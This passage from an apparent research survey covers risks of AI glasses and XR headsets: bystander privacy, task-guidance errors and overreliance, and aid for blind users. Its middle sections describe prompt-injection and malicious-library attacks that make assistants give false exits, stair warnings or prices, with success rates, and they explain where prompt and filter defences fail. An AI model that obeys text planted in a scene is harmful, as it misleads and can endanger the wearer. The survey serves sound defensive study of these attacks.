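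However, a wearer's attention to someone doesn't show that the person has consented to being recorded. A man harassing a woman looks at her and talks to her, so BystandAR would probably treat her as his conversation partner and leave her face visible. Most AI glasses also lack the eye tracking that BystandAR relies on. Glasses would have to recognise people to blur them according to what they had agreed to, and biometric law could then apply. Blurring every face avoids this but, as with Samsung's glasses, makes the assistant less useful to blind wearers.

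Another approach lets bystanders send a signal. In I-Pic, presented by Paarijaat Aditya and colleagues in 2016, people set a preference on their phone, which broadcast it by short-range radio. Participating cameras then edited the picture to match. Tests showed this was practical on the hardware of the time, including with several people in a scene. A newer prototype, BystandARIA, uses lights worn by the bystander, according to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, but another computer processes the camera feed, so the original picture has to leave the glasses before it is processed.

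Opt-out signals put the burden on people who do not want to be recorded. They have to carry a working device, and the signal only works with cameras that follow the system. A radio signal also shows that someone nearby does not want to be recorded, but not which face is theirs. I-Pic solved this by comparing facial features under encryption, so people who did not want to appear in pictures first had to give the system data about their faces.

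Cameras could instead switch off in sensitive places. PlaceAvoider, which Robert Templeman and colleagues presented in 2014, let wearers list rooms such as bathrooms and bedrooms, then flagged pictures from those rooms before apps could use them. In tests on five sets of first-person images, it worked well despite blur and movement. But the camera still had to take the picture, and the wearer chose the rooms, so it guarded against accidents but could not stop a wearer who wanted to film. Satellite positioning would not need a picture, but indoors it is often off by several metres, so it could not reliably tell a changing room from the shop floor.

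A transmitter at the door would let the owner of a sauna or clinic choose whether glasses can record inside. In 2016 Apple received a patent on an infrared signal that could stop phones from recording at a concert. The same signal could stop people from filming police violence or unsafe conditions at work, so the law would have to limit who could use a transmitter. Manufacturers would also have to agree to make glasses that respond to the signal, and older glasses might continue to record.

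## Attacks that make an assistant misreport its surroundings

An attacker can make an AI assistant give a false answer without breaking into the model or the company's servers. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Evil Vizier* on four systems, running on Meta's Quest 3 and Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headsets, the Ray-Ban Meta glasses and an Android device.

The attacker in these tests could change what was in the picture sent with a user's question, add words to the question, or play another answer over the real one. They could not change the model or stop a question that the app had already sent. As a result, the user gets a wrong answer even though they asked an honest question and the model worked normally.

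An attacker can make an assistant misreport its surroundings through shared software or through the physical scene. Developers often add third-party libraries, which are ready-made code written by others, to their apps. Many XR apps use Unity, a game engine that gives every library in an app access to the same scene. A library that supplies 3D models can therefore also detect when the user asks a question, or put its own objects in view. In the physical scene, anyone can put up a sign in a camera's view.

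### The four demonstrations

The attack on the Quest 3 targeted QuestCameraKit, sample code for apps that send a camera picture and a spoken question to GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues credit the code to Meta, although their reference list names a developer, R. Coviello. A malicious library detected the user's question and sent a second one, whose answer drowned out the answer to the first. Users who asked for a description of the scene heard an unrelated story or a refusal, and those who asked the way to the door heard the wrong direction.

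Outsiders can't easily modify the software on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, so the researchers changed only what was in front of the glasses. When they put a misleading sticker on a packet of pecan shortbread, the glasses identified it as another brand's chocolate chip cookies and reported 200 calories instead of 170. When a computer screen showed planted text, the assistant did not describe the screen and instead announced a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora. The glasses also missed a metal spoon in a microwave, but that was a model error that occurred without an attack.

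XR-Objects, a Google research system for Android, labels real products with their name, price and calorie count. It sent Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model a screenshot that included virtual content, so the model also received faint text that a malicious library had drawn. The system then showed a drink's price as $9,999. Other planted text made it describe a product as free of allergens, or expired food as safe to eat.

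LLMR, a Microsoft research system that ran on the HoloLens 2, turns written requests into code for virtual objects. In this attack, the library added words to the user's request. Someone who asked for a sphere got a cube, or an invisible object that blocked their interaction with the scene. Some of the generated code deleted other objects or recorded the user's location.

These examples show that the attacks are possible, but Zhang and colleagues give no success rates for them. They also had trouble finding text that misled QuestCameraKit. The glasses ran on Meta's Llama models at the time, so they may respond differently now.

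A library that can draw in the scene could draw a false price itself, but planting text for the model gives the attacker two advantages. The false price appears in the app's own label, and because the model recognises objects, the same text can affect whatever product the user looks at.

### How the harm differs from a wrong chatbot answer

A headset user may already be following the assistant's wrong directions before checking them, while someone who reads a wrong chatbot answer at a desk can usually stop and check it in another window. A false label on a real drink also stays attached as the user moves around it, and it looks like a correct one.

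In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to deceptive virtual content. Their 26 participants used four Apple Vision Pro apps for building, tidying, shopping and walking. The apps attacked users by adding virtual objects or changing how real ones looked, and each attack altered the behaviour of 85% to 100% of participants. The researchers designed this content in advance instead of generating it with AI, but a compromised assistant could display the same content.

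In the walking task, 88% of participants detoured around obstacles even though they recognised them as virtual. Stepping around a virtual box takes little effort and is harmless in an empty room, but the same detour could take someone towards a staircase. No participant suspected an attack, although people in a university study have good reason to trust the app they are given.

People wearing a closed headset see the room only through its cameras, so they also lose the easiest check, which is to look for themselves. Wang and colleagues cite SwitchAR, a 2025 experiment in which a headset secretly replaced 20 people's live view of the room with a reconstruction, and none of them spontaneously noticed. Sighted people wearing AI glasses can still look directly, for example to read the calories on the packet. They are more vulnerable to a false answer when they can't check it, such as when the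 packet is in a language they don't know.

### Instructions planted in physical scenes

Prompt injection means planting text or other content where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works through a camera because a vision-language model processes the wearer's question and the words on a wall together and can't reliably tell which instructions to follow.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant measurements for glasses in *Devil in the Lens*. They put printed instructions in indoor scenes, took more than 200 photos with Meta glasses, and gave the photos directly to 12 models rather than using the glasses' own assistant. In one task, text near an exit sign was meant to make the model give the opposite direction. In another, text near stairs was meant to make it say the way ahead was flat. An attack counted as successful only if the model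 gave the false answer without attributing it to the planted text.

The table shows success rates for six of the models, before and after the researchers added a filter that blurs suspicious text.

| Model | Wrong exit direction | With filter | Stairs reported as safe | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 12% | 100% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% | 0% | 88% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 8% | 0% | – |
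| GPT-4o | 0% | – | 62% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | – | 62% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 0% | 19% | 8% |

Most of the paper's scores are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 tests for each model and task, so small differences between models mean little. The table has no results for scenes without planted text, so some of the wrong directions may be ordinary mistakes. But the planted text probably caused most of the errors, because the rates fell sharply when the filter blurred it. The real-world maximum of 60% in the abstract seems to be an average across tasks, since the strongest attacks reached 100%.

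Larger models were often easier to mislead than smaller ones from the same family. One likely reason is that larger models read small or tilted text better, and a model can only follow an instruction it can read. This complicates Zhang and colleagues' advice to use the strongest model available, because a stronger model may be better both at noticing a spoon in a microwave and at reading a malicious sign. All the models tested are older than today's best, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

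Distance limited the attacks more than light or viewing angle did. The average success rate across tasks fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at 2.5 metres against Qwen3-VL-235B, and from 26% to zero against GPT-4o.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, put whiteboards and other objects with planted text in an office, a home and a suburban street. One text told the model to describe the place as a library. The attack misled GPT-4o-mini in 56% of real-world images and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 52%. A model did not count as misled if it only mentioned the sign. The 216 images included blurred, cropped and rotated copies, so there were fewer than 216 separate scenes.

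Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, report much higher success rates, from 80% to 98% across six older models in navigation tests with a camera on a small vehicle. However, they counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained the attacker's chosen word, so a model that warned "a sign is telling me to say stop" would have counted as fooled. They also describe the attack as highly robust to changes in viewing angle, but in their tests its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 93% when the camera faced the text to 12% at 60 degrees.

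### How realistic the attackers are

An attacker who writes a malicious library needs a developer to include it in an app that people use. That is plausible, because developers routinely install code they have not read. The examples so far have a small reach, though, because XR-Objects and LLMR are research systems and QuestCameraKit is sample code for developers.

Planting text in a scene requires much less skill. An attacker doesn't need to know the wearer's exact question, because people near an exit sign tend to ask about the exit. But the text has to be close to the camera, and anyone nearby can read it. Li and colleagues tried less noticeable versions in foreign languages and in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. Only the ink would require extra equipment, a suitable lamp at the scene.

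The most plausible attacker may be an advertiser. A food company controls what is printed on its packets and would gain if glasses described its product more favourably than a rival's. It could put text meant for the assistant in the small print, which few shoppers read, although the wearer would have to hold the packet close for the camera to read it. Someone who wants to harm a stranger, for example by misdirecting them down a flight of stairs, has a rarer motive and would have to wait for a suitable target to ask the assistant for help.

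### Separating the wearer's request from text in the scene

The simplest defence is a prompt telling the model to obey the wearer and ignore instructions in the picture. Li and Chen tested this in virtual rooms and streets, where it cut the attack's success rate from 63% to 49% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 65% to 43% against GPT-4o-mini. A more specialised prompt brought both rates down to just over 40%. The basic weakness of these defences is that they rely on the model under attack to work out which instructions to follow and which to ignore.

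Li and Chen showed this weakness more clearly by asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to output a code word whenever a picture contained instructions. The model missed every planted instruction and raised a false alarm on 14% of clean pictures. The planted text apparently overrode the request to look for it.

Filtering text before the model sees the picture works better. Ling and colleagues found that masking all text gave the most protection of the defences they tried, but it would make glasses useless for reading a menu or a street sign. Li and colleagues tested a more selective filter. One program finds text in the picture, a small language model scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction, and the software blurs pieces that score above 0.7.

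The filter's results look good, but real signs often give instructions too, such as "Do not enter" or "Use other door", and blurring them could remove the warning the wearer most needs. Li and colleagues say the effect on ordinary use is limited but give no figure, and they leave tests against more varied attacks to later work. An attacker who knew about the filter could word the false message as plain information, such as "Level floor ahead".

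They also tested a defence inside the model, which compares the model's internal representations of the original and filtered pictures and weakens the parts that differ most. On Llama 3.2, this cut wrong exit directions from 35% to 8%. But the defence relies on the filtered picture, so the filter's mistakes may affect it too, and only someone who can modify the model can use it.

Misleading text is easier to defend against when it is virtual, because the system can identify what it has drawn. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing virtual text from pictures before sending them to the model, or marking which parts are virtual. Either step should have stopped the model from treating the faint text in XR-Objects as part of the scene, but the team did not test this. Neither step would protect against physical text, such as a sticker on a biscuit packet.

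### Isolating libraries and checking generated code

Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, assume that the operating system keeps apps apart and cannot be compromised. Zhang and colleagues describe engines in which libraries share almost everything. Both can be right, because an operating system can stop one app from reading another's memory even when an app the user trusts contains a malicious library.

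Zhang and colleagues advise developers to keep the signals that mark a question, and the text fields that hold it, private to the app's own code. This would block the routes they used on the Quest 3 and the HoloLens and takes little work, but it relies on every developer doing it correctly. A stronger design would run each library separately and give it only what it needs, so that a library of 3D furniture could place a chair but not read the user's question. This would require changes to Unity and similar engines, and passing data between separate parts could slow down apps that have to redraw the scene many times a second. None of these papers tested such a design. Han and colleagues report that the XR researchers at their workshop wanted security built into the whole system from the start, because fixes in individual apps come too late.

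Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to look for signs of an attack in 14 malicious requests and the code generated from them. It flagged four of the requests and four pieces of code, which together exposed six of the 14 attacks. The test included only malicious examples, so it doesn't show how much harmless code GPT-5 would have rejected. LLMR's own checking model, which was designed to fix programming errors, let all the attacks through.

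Limiting what generated code can do looks more promising than using another model to check whether the code seems safe. Code that draws a sphere doesn't need the user's location or permission to delete other objects, so the system could refuse both without working out anyone's intentions. It would still struggle to decide whether to block an invisible object in front of the user, because ordinary apps also use them, for example to detect when a hand touches something.

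### Detecting harmful overlays

Virtual content can hide a real object or change what it seems to mean. Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova (2025), in *ViDDAR*, give the example of a virtual navigation arrow that covers a stop sign. Their system asks a vision-language model in advance which real objects matter. Faster software then finds those objects and calculates how much of each is hidden:

share hidden = pixels of the object that virtual content covers ÷ all pixels of the object

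If an arrow covers 2,000 of a stop sign's 5,000 pixels, the share is 40%. The system raises an alarm if the share exceeds a set limit. The check takes about half a second because the slow model has already run.

Changes of meaning are harder to detect. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) shows how a few virtual strokes turn "Exit 3" into "Exit 8". Its detection system, VIM-Sense, extracts the text from the views with and without virtual content, then uses a vision-language model to check whether the difference could mislead someone. ContrAR, a newer benchmark from Xiu, Jiang and colleagues, uses 312 videos recorded on a Quest 3. It tests whether a model given only the combined view can tell if virtual items contradict each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside the words "Restroom is on the right".

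| System and model | What it looks for | Accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViDDAR, GPT-4o | Hidden real objects | 92% | 0.5 seconds |
| ViDDAR, GPT-4o | False impressions of real objects | 82% | 9.6 seconds |
| VIM-Sense, GPT-4o | Changed, hidden or added information | 89% | 7.1 seconds |
| ContrAR, GPT-5 | Contradictory virtual items | 88% | 19.3 seconds |
| ContrAR, GPT-4o | Contradictory virtual items | 85% | 7.3 seconds |

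The slower detectors could check a price label before the user buys something, but would often be too late for a navigation arrow, because someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about ten metres in seven seconds and 27 metres in 19. ContrAR's approach also misses a single false label that nothing else contradicts, such as the $9,999 price on a drink. ViDDAR and VIM-Sense can compare the label with the real scene, but they need the original camera picture, which some platforms withhold from ordinary apps.

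The accuracy figures also overstate how useful the detectors would be in daily life, because about half of the VIM-Sense and ContrAR examples contained attacks. VIM-Sense caught 215 of 241 manipulated scenes and raised false alarms on 24 of 211 harmless ones. Suppose ten in 10,000 scenes were manipulated. At the same error rates, VIM-Sense would catch nine and raise about 1,140 false alarms, and most people would soon switch it off. When Xiu and Gorlatova told the model to assume that users are easily confused, it caught 13 more attacks, but false alarms rose from 24 to 125.

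A detector that relies on a vision-language model may itself be open to prompt injection, as Li and Chen's code-word test suggests. Fixed rules avoid that problem. Arya, an older research system that the ViDDAR paper describes, changed or removed virtual content that covered listed objects such as people and road signs. It couldn't recognise new kinds of danger, but text on a wall sign couldn't override its rules.

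### Telling the user where an answer came from

Wang and colleagues propose that headsets show the origin of virtual content, but they did not test this. Their results suggest that marking content as virtual would not be enough, because people who recognised product information as virtual still used it to choose what to buy. A more useful mark would name the source, so that users could tell a shop's price from one that an unknown library had supplied.

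Glasses without a display would have to do this in speech. "A sign says the floor ahead is flat" is a safer answer than "The floor ahead is flat", because it lets the wearer decide whether to trust the sign. Both Li and colleagues and Li and Chen scored such answers as failed attacks, but they measured how often models attributed planted text without being asked. No experiment here tested whether hearing the source changes what a wearer does. Naming a source for every answer would become tiresome, so an assistant might do it only when the answer depends on written text or affects where the wearer walks or what they eat.

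## Generated instructions for physical tasks

An AI assistant can mislead the wearer even when no one has attacked it. For example, an assistant that watches through the camera and guides someone through baking a cake may not notice that they used salt instead of sugar. The cake will then be ruined even if every later instruction is correct. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models were fairly accurate about the steps of a task but often missed mistakes and spoke at the wrong moments. Experiments with headsets suggest that people often follow wrong guidance even after being warned that it may be wrong.

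### How live guidance works

The assistant starts with a plan, which may come from a recipe, a manual or the model itself. It then repeats four steps until the task is finished:

1. It works out from recent video which step the person is on and whether they have completed it.
2. It checks whether they have made a mistake, such as skipping a step or picking up the wrong part.
3. It chooses what to tell them next, either the next step in the plan or a way to repair the mistake.
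4. It decides when to speak and, on a device with a display, where to put the instruction.

*Plan, Watch, Recover* (Kundu, Shrivastava and colleagues at Meta, 2026) divides this work between two models. A planner lists the steps and describes what the camera should see during the current step and once it is complete. A second model watches the video at two frames a second and repeatedly chooses whether to speak. It can't process a whole session at once, so it gets the last eight seconds and up to 14 earlier clips from moments when the plan changed. When it speaks, the planner moves on to the next step or adds one to repair a mistake. The planner doesn't run while the second model is silent, which saves computing power, but a mistake that the second model misses never reaches the planner.

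Many mistakes are hard to see. In *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?*, Bhattacharyya, Xu and colleagues (2025) labelled 445 mistakes in their main set of test videos of people cooking. Of these, 156 were mistakes in technique, 113 in measurement and 110 in preparation, and the rest involved timing or temperature. To catch a measurement error, a model may have to distinguish a teaspoon of sugar from a tablespoon while a hand covers half the spoon.

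When an assistant should speak depends on the person as well as the task. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied two sets of recordings in which human instructors guided people remotely. Instructors needed to say something after only 13% of completed steps when people had seen the recipe beforehand, but after 66% when people depended on the instructor for each step. An assistant that announces the next step whenever the last one ends would therefore annoy the first group. ProMemAssist, a research system described in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, weighs the importance of a message against how much it would disturb what the user is keeping in mind, then delivers, delays or drops the message.

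Glasses without a display can give instructions only by voice, so the instructions have to identify a part, such as a screw, in words. A headset can mark the screw with an arrow, but this adds a source of error, because an arrow on the wrong screw makes an otherwise correct instruction wrong.

### What models get wrong

In *GuideMe*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 473 videos of people cooking, exercising, handling objects and doing everyday tasks. At each test moment, a model received the last 60 seconds of video and a record of the guidance so far, and had to either give guidance or answer "Silent". The correct choice was guidance at some moments and silence at others. The table shows how often each model made the wrong choice, which we calculated from the paper's results.

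| Model | Stayed silent when guidance was due | Spoke when silence was due |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67% | 18% |

Liu and colleagues write that Gemini 3 Pro missed 22% of the interventions it should have made, but the 22% is a share of all test moments, including those when silence was right. No model did well at both giving guidance when it was needed and staying silent when it wasn't. One missed two-thirds of the moments when the person needed guidance, and the others interrupted constantly.

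The models also sometimes spoke at the right moment but said the wrong thing. On a scale of 0 to 100, with a missed moment counting as zero, Gemini 3 Pro scored 33 for ordinary instructions, 20 for pointing out errors and 23 for corrections. In one video, a person making a pizza in a mug reached for the sauce, and the assistant should have told them to use marinara rather than salsa. GPT-5.2 told them to spread a tablespoon of pizza sauce on top. Gemini 3.1 Pro named marinara, but as a routine instruction.

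These scores are also generous because the model was given a record of earlier guidance that was always correct. When the researchers replaced this record with the model's own earlier statements in 100 videos, the share of needed guidance that GPT-5.2 missed rose from 30% to 75%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025, when Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised 39% of completed steps if each step was tested separately but only 19% in continuous video. If the assistant fails to register that a person has finished chopping onions, it will judge everything they do next against the wrong step.

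The models in GuideMe are no longer the best available, but a newer one also did badly. Zhao and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Live, released in September 2026, on their recordings of human instructors. They scored guidance from 0 to 1, giving 0 if it was wrong, missing or too early or late to be useful. For unrequested guidance, Gemini scored 0.06 on one set of recordings and 0.02 on the other, while the human instructors scored 0.92 and 0.88. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers based the correct content and timing on what these same instructors had said. A different good instructor would probably have scored lower.

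Timing explains part of the failure. When Zhao and colleagues told Gemini exactly when to speak, its score on the first set rose from 0.06 to 0.26, and to 0.35 when they also described what was happening in the video. *LiveCue* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which Qwen3.8-27B watched live video and failed to report 55 events it had been told to look out for. When the researchers stopped the video at those points and asked whether the event had happened, the model recognised 54 of them. However, these events were named in advance, unlike a cook's mistakes.

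Letting the model speak more freely improves its unrequested guidance but makes it very repetitive. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of their own assistant that decided directly whether to speak. It scored more than twice as high for unrequested guidance as the more selective version, but it made about 15 remarks a minute, and more than 60% of them repeated something it had already told the user.

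A plan can make an assistant worse at noticing mistakes. Kundu and colleagues filmed 700 videos with Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and in some of them people deliberately left out, swapped or replaced steps. Claude Opus 4.6 interrupted at 72% of these deviations without a plan, but at only 28% with a generated plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 69% to 46%. The researchers think a plan makes models more likely to stay silent. It probably also leads them to see what they expect. These rates count any interruption at the right moment, whatever the model said, so they favor models that talk a lot. GPT-5.2 scored 99% without a plan because it talked almost constantly.

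Training helped Meta's own system, which was built on Llama 4. It interrupted at 79% of the deviations when using a plan it had generated, but its recovery advice averaged only 2.7 on a scale of 1 to 5. With a perfect plan, which no real assistant would have, the figures were 99.6% and 4.8.

All these tests used recorded video, in which the person can't respond to the assistant. In *User-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs for Activity Assistance*, Verghese and colleagues (2025) had 18 people cook while wearing camera glasses and following a model's guidance. They found that scores on recordings did not indicate how well the models did live. A live user can ask a question or ignore a silly remark, which may make a weak assistant more useful than its score suggests. But they can also follow a wrong instruction, a risk that recordings don't capture because the person in them never heard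 the assistant.

### Mistakes that never happened

A hallucination in task guidance can be an invented step, a part that isn't on the table, or a mistake the person never made. In an example from *EgoErrorVQA* (2026), someone attaching a track to a model vehicle asked whether they had used the wrong part. They had used the right one, but Video-LLaVA, an older AI model, answered that they had used a wheel. The question may have encouraged this answer by suggesting a mistake. People are especially likely to ask such questions when they are unsure of their work, and a false yes could lead them to take apart something they had built correctly.

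False alarms are also a problem because people do most steps correctly. Suppose a person makes one mistake in a ten-step task, and the assistant catches 70% of mistakes but also objects to 20% of correct steps. It would average 0.7 correct warnings and 1.8 false ones per task, so about 72% of its warnings would be wrong. Someone who learns to ignore the warnings will also ignore the correct ones.

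### Ten steps in a row

If an assistant gets each instruction right 90% of the time and errors are independent, it will get all of a ten-step recipe right only 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). To get the whole recipe right 90% of the time, it would need to get each instruction right about 99% of the time.

In practice, errors tend to cluster, because an assistant that has lost its place may get the next five steps wrong. At the same overall accuracy, clustering produces more runs with no errors, but the remaining runs have more errors each. Errors also differ in severity, since adding pepper before salt won't spoil a soup, but one wrong wire can destroy a circuit.

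Users can correct some of the errors. If they notice half of the wrong instructions and do the right thing instead, only 5% of steps go wrong, and the chance of ten correct steps rises from 35% to 60%. But they may also reject instructions that were right. Both kinds of error can be measured as rates:

overreliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

underreliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

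Suppose that people who reject wrong advice do the right thing, and those who reject right advice make a mistake. If a is the share of advice that is right, o the overreliance rate and u the underreliance rate, then:

chance that a step goes right = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

If an assistant is 90% accurate and its user follows half of the wrong instructions (50% overreliance) and rejects one in 20 of the right ones (5% underreliance), each step goes right 90.5% of the time, and all ten go right 37% of the time. Rejecting those right instructions cancels nearly all the benefit of catching half of the wrong ones. An assistant that is usually right is hard to supervise because even a small tendency to second-guess it does a lot of damage.

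*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that some researchers instead measure reliance by the accuracy of people's decisions after right or wrong advice. Accuracy is easier to interpret, but on its own it doesn't show whether someone followed the advice or made the same mistake independently.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025), which tested AI advice outside XR, found that overreliance rose with users' reported trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and underreliance rose as trust fell (−0.74 to −0.90). The researchers grouped the interactions by trust level before calculating these correlations, which removes much of the variation between people and makes the link look stronger than it would be for any one user.

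### When the arrow points to the wrong object

In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested what people do when a headset misdirects them. They analysed results from 56 psychology students who wore a HoloLens 2 and searched a room for one of 48 objects made of toy bricks. Before each search, the students saw a picture of the target for five seconds. They then searched without help, with an arrow pointing at the target, with a small map that marked it, or with the picture still in view.

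For half of the students, the help was wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials, the target was missing, and the arrow or map indicated a similar object of a different colour and shape. The students knew that the help might be wrong and could answer that the target was not there.

Students were correct 89% of the time when the arrow was right but only 13% of the time when it was wrong, so the overreliance rate was as high as 87%. The map had almost the same effect. The researchers attribute most of these errors to blind following, but the similar object made this a hard test, and some students may have checked the object against a fading memory and missed the difference. The sample was also small, with 28 people who each saw two wrong arrows.

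Even so, the arrows were useful overall. With 17% of them wrong, the students' average accuracy would be about 76%, compared with 65% without help. If students kept following arrows at the same rate, the arrows would stop being useful only when about a third were wrong. Average accuracy is a reasonable guide for a task like finding a toy brick, but not for one like choosing which cable to cut, where a single mistake could be serious.

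*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people judge AI advice better when it appears in the space around them. In a two-storey building, 32 people wearing an Apple Vision Pro had 20 seconds to choose which of four virtual coffee machines would take the least time, including the walk and the queue. They saw the machines either through the walls or on a flat map. An AI suggested the best machine in five of every eight trials, a middling one in two and the worst in one.

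People relied on the AI less appropriately with the X-ray view than with the map, mainly by following bad suggestions, although the researchers had expected the X-ray view to help. Participants earned one point for choosing the best machine and half a point for a middling one. The median score was 0.70 with the X-ray view and 0.88 with the map. Always following the AI would have earned 0.75, so people using the X-ray view must also have rejected some good suggestions.

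The X-ray view was harder to use even without AI, with a median score of 0.66 compared with 0.88 for the map, so people may have relied on the AI because they found distances hard to judge, and not only because the advice looked real. The AI didn't raise the median score with the map.

Both views were inside the headset, so this study doesn't test whether the same advice would be safer on a phone. Warden and colleagues describe an older military experiment that offers a closer comparison. Soldiers searched for enemy targets with cues that were right 85% of the time, shown either on a handheld display or as an arrow in a headset. The arrow helped more than the handheld display when the cue was right, but did more harm when it was wrong. There seems to be no equivalent test comparing generated instructions on AI glasses and on a phone.

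People may keep using guidance they know is poor. In *Scene Awareness While Using Multiple Navigation Aids in AR Search* (2025), many participants left all the navigation aids on although they could see that the arrows were unstable and inaccurate. Participants also paid less attention to their surroundings with a radar display than without any aid. Guidance in a headset can therefore also distract people from hazards, such as a pan that starts smoking while the cook is watching an arrow.

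### Whether experience helps

A skilled cook should be better than a beginner at spotting a wrong instruction, because they know what the dough ought to look like. None of these studies of wrong cues compared experts with beginners, and most participants were students doing an unfamiliar task.

*Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026) compared how novices and experts performed with different kinds of visual guidance, but it did not test incorrect guidance. A line showing the needle's path made novices more accurate but could slow them down. For experts, a window that focused on the target area was associated with faster work and fewer needle withdrawals. People often liked colour cues that did not consistently make them more accurate, so user preference is a poor basis for choosing guidance.

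### Remedies and what they cost

A general warning does not seem to be enough. Warden and colleagues told their participants that the cues might be wrong, but the arrow still misled them most of the time. No group received wrong cues without the warning, so the warning may have helped a little.

**Showing the model's confidence** can help users see which instructions to doubt. In a 2020 experiment with ordinary screens, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that it brought people's trust closer to the model's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. People who doubt an instruction still need a way to find the right one. Showing confidence also doesn't help when the model misses a mistake, because there is then no warning to show a confidence score for.

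**Explanations** often fail too. The coffee-machine study cites several experiments in which they increased overreliance, probably because people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality instead of examining it. But *Adjust for Trust* cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% by giving reasons for the advice when the user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. To do the same, an assistant on glasses would need to measure the wearer's trust in it. The experiment did this by asking people repeatedly, which few cooks would tolerate.

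**Highlighting the evidence** lets people see what the model based its answer on. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) used AR to show which parts of an object a recognition model had relied on. In interviews, some users said they trusted the model more because they could see what it was using, while one trusted it less after discovering more of its problems. Either reaction could be sensible, but the interviews don't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers.

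The evidence is better for giving people something to check against. In Warden and colleagues' experiment, people who kept a picture of the target in view were right 43% of the time when the real target was missing, compared with 13% for those who followed the arrow. (The paper gives the first figure as 57% in one place, but its error rate of about 60% fits 43%.) People took longer with the picture than with no help at all. For a cook, the equivalent would be a photo of how the batter should look at this stage.

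**Forced checks** make people think before they act. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that measures such as requiring people to decide before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *Adjust for Trust* reports that adding pauses when trust was high also reduced overreliance.

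In *From Following to Understanding*, Zhang, Yan and Suzuki (2025) tried to counter the risk that AR instructions lead people to follow steps without thinking about them. They had 16 people make coffee and build a circuit with instructions in a headset. When the instructions came with questions about why a step mattered or what would happen if it changed, people did better in a quiz afterwards and looked up more information. The instructions were correct, so the study didn't test whether the questions would help anyone notice a wrong instruction.

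Nobody seems to have measured the effect of forced checks in live guidance on glasses. People would tolerate them most easily if the assistant used them only before steps that are dangerous or hard to undo. If a ten-step task has two such steps and each instruction is right 90% of the time, the assistant gets both right 81% of the time. A check that caught four out of five wrong instructions would raise this to 96%. The check should make the person look at something other than the assistant's answer, such as the label on the bottle or the switch on the fuse box, because tapping "OK" would soon become a habit. A person who can't see the label would need another way to check it.

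## Scene descriptions for blind and low-vision users

People who are blind or have low vision (some sight, but too little for many everyday tasks) probably gain the most from AI descriptions, but they also have the most trouble checking them. A sighted person who doubts an assistant's description of a medicine label can read the label, while a blind person needs another sense, another device or another person. In recent studies, models usually described a scene correctly but made many mistakes about details, such as a dose or the position of a door.

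### What people use the apps and glasses for

Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people to sighted volunteers by video call, also has an AI feature, Be My AI. The user takes a photo, hears a description and can ask follow-up questions. Microsoft's Seeing AI and the Envision app have similar features. Meta's glasses let the wearer ask questions by voice, keeping both hands free for a cane, a guide dog or a shopping basket. In August 2026 Meta said it would donate 15,000 pairs to an Irish sight-loss charity (Moon, 2026, *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses*).

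Most of the evidence comes from phone apps. Glasses use the same kind of model, but the wearer has to aim the camera by turning their head or holding the object up.

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed record of daily use in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. In late 2024 they gave an app built on GPT-4o to 20 blind and low-vision people, who each used it for two weeks. The participants, who all had experience with such apps, made 551 diary entries, about two-thirds of them in homes. They mostly wanted to identify objects and read text. One woman checked on her guide dog while running on a treadmill. A man preparing to move house used the app to find labelled boxes. He also asked it about a patch of dirt by the pavement to find out whether someone had collected the furniture he had left there.

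Trials with set tasks have also gone fairly well. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes one in which 13 people tried six everyday scenarios and succeeded in 63 of 78 attempts. In another, 12 people tried two stages of collecting a parcel from a public locker: using the touchscreen and finding the open door, which the researchers simulated. Assistance raised their success rate and helped them find the door faster, but it did not significantly change their time on the touchscreen.

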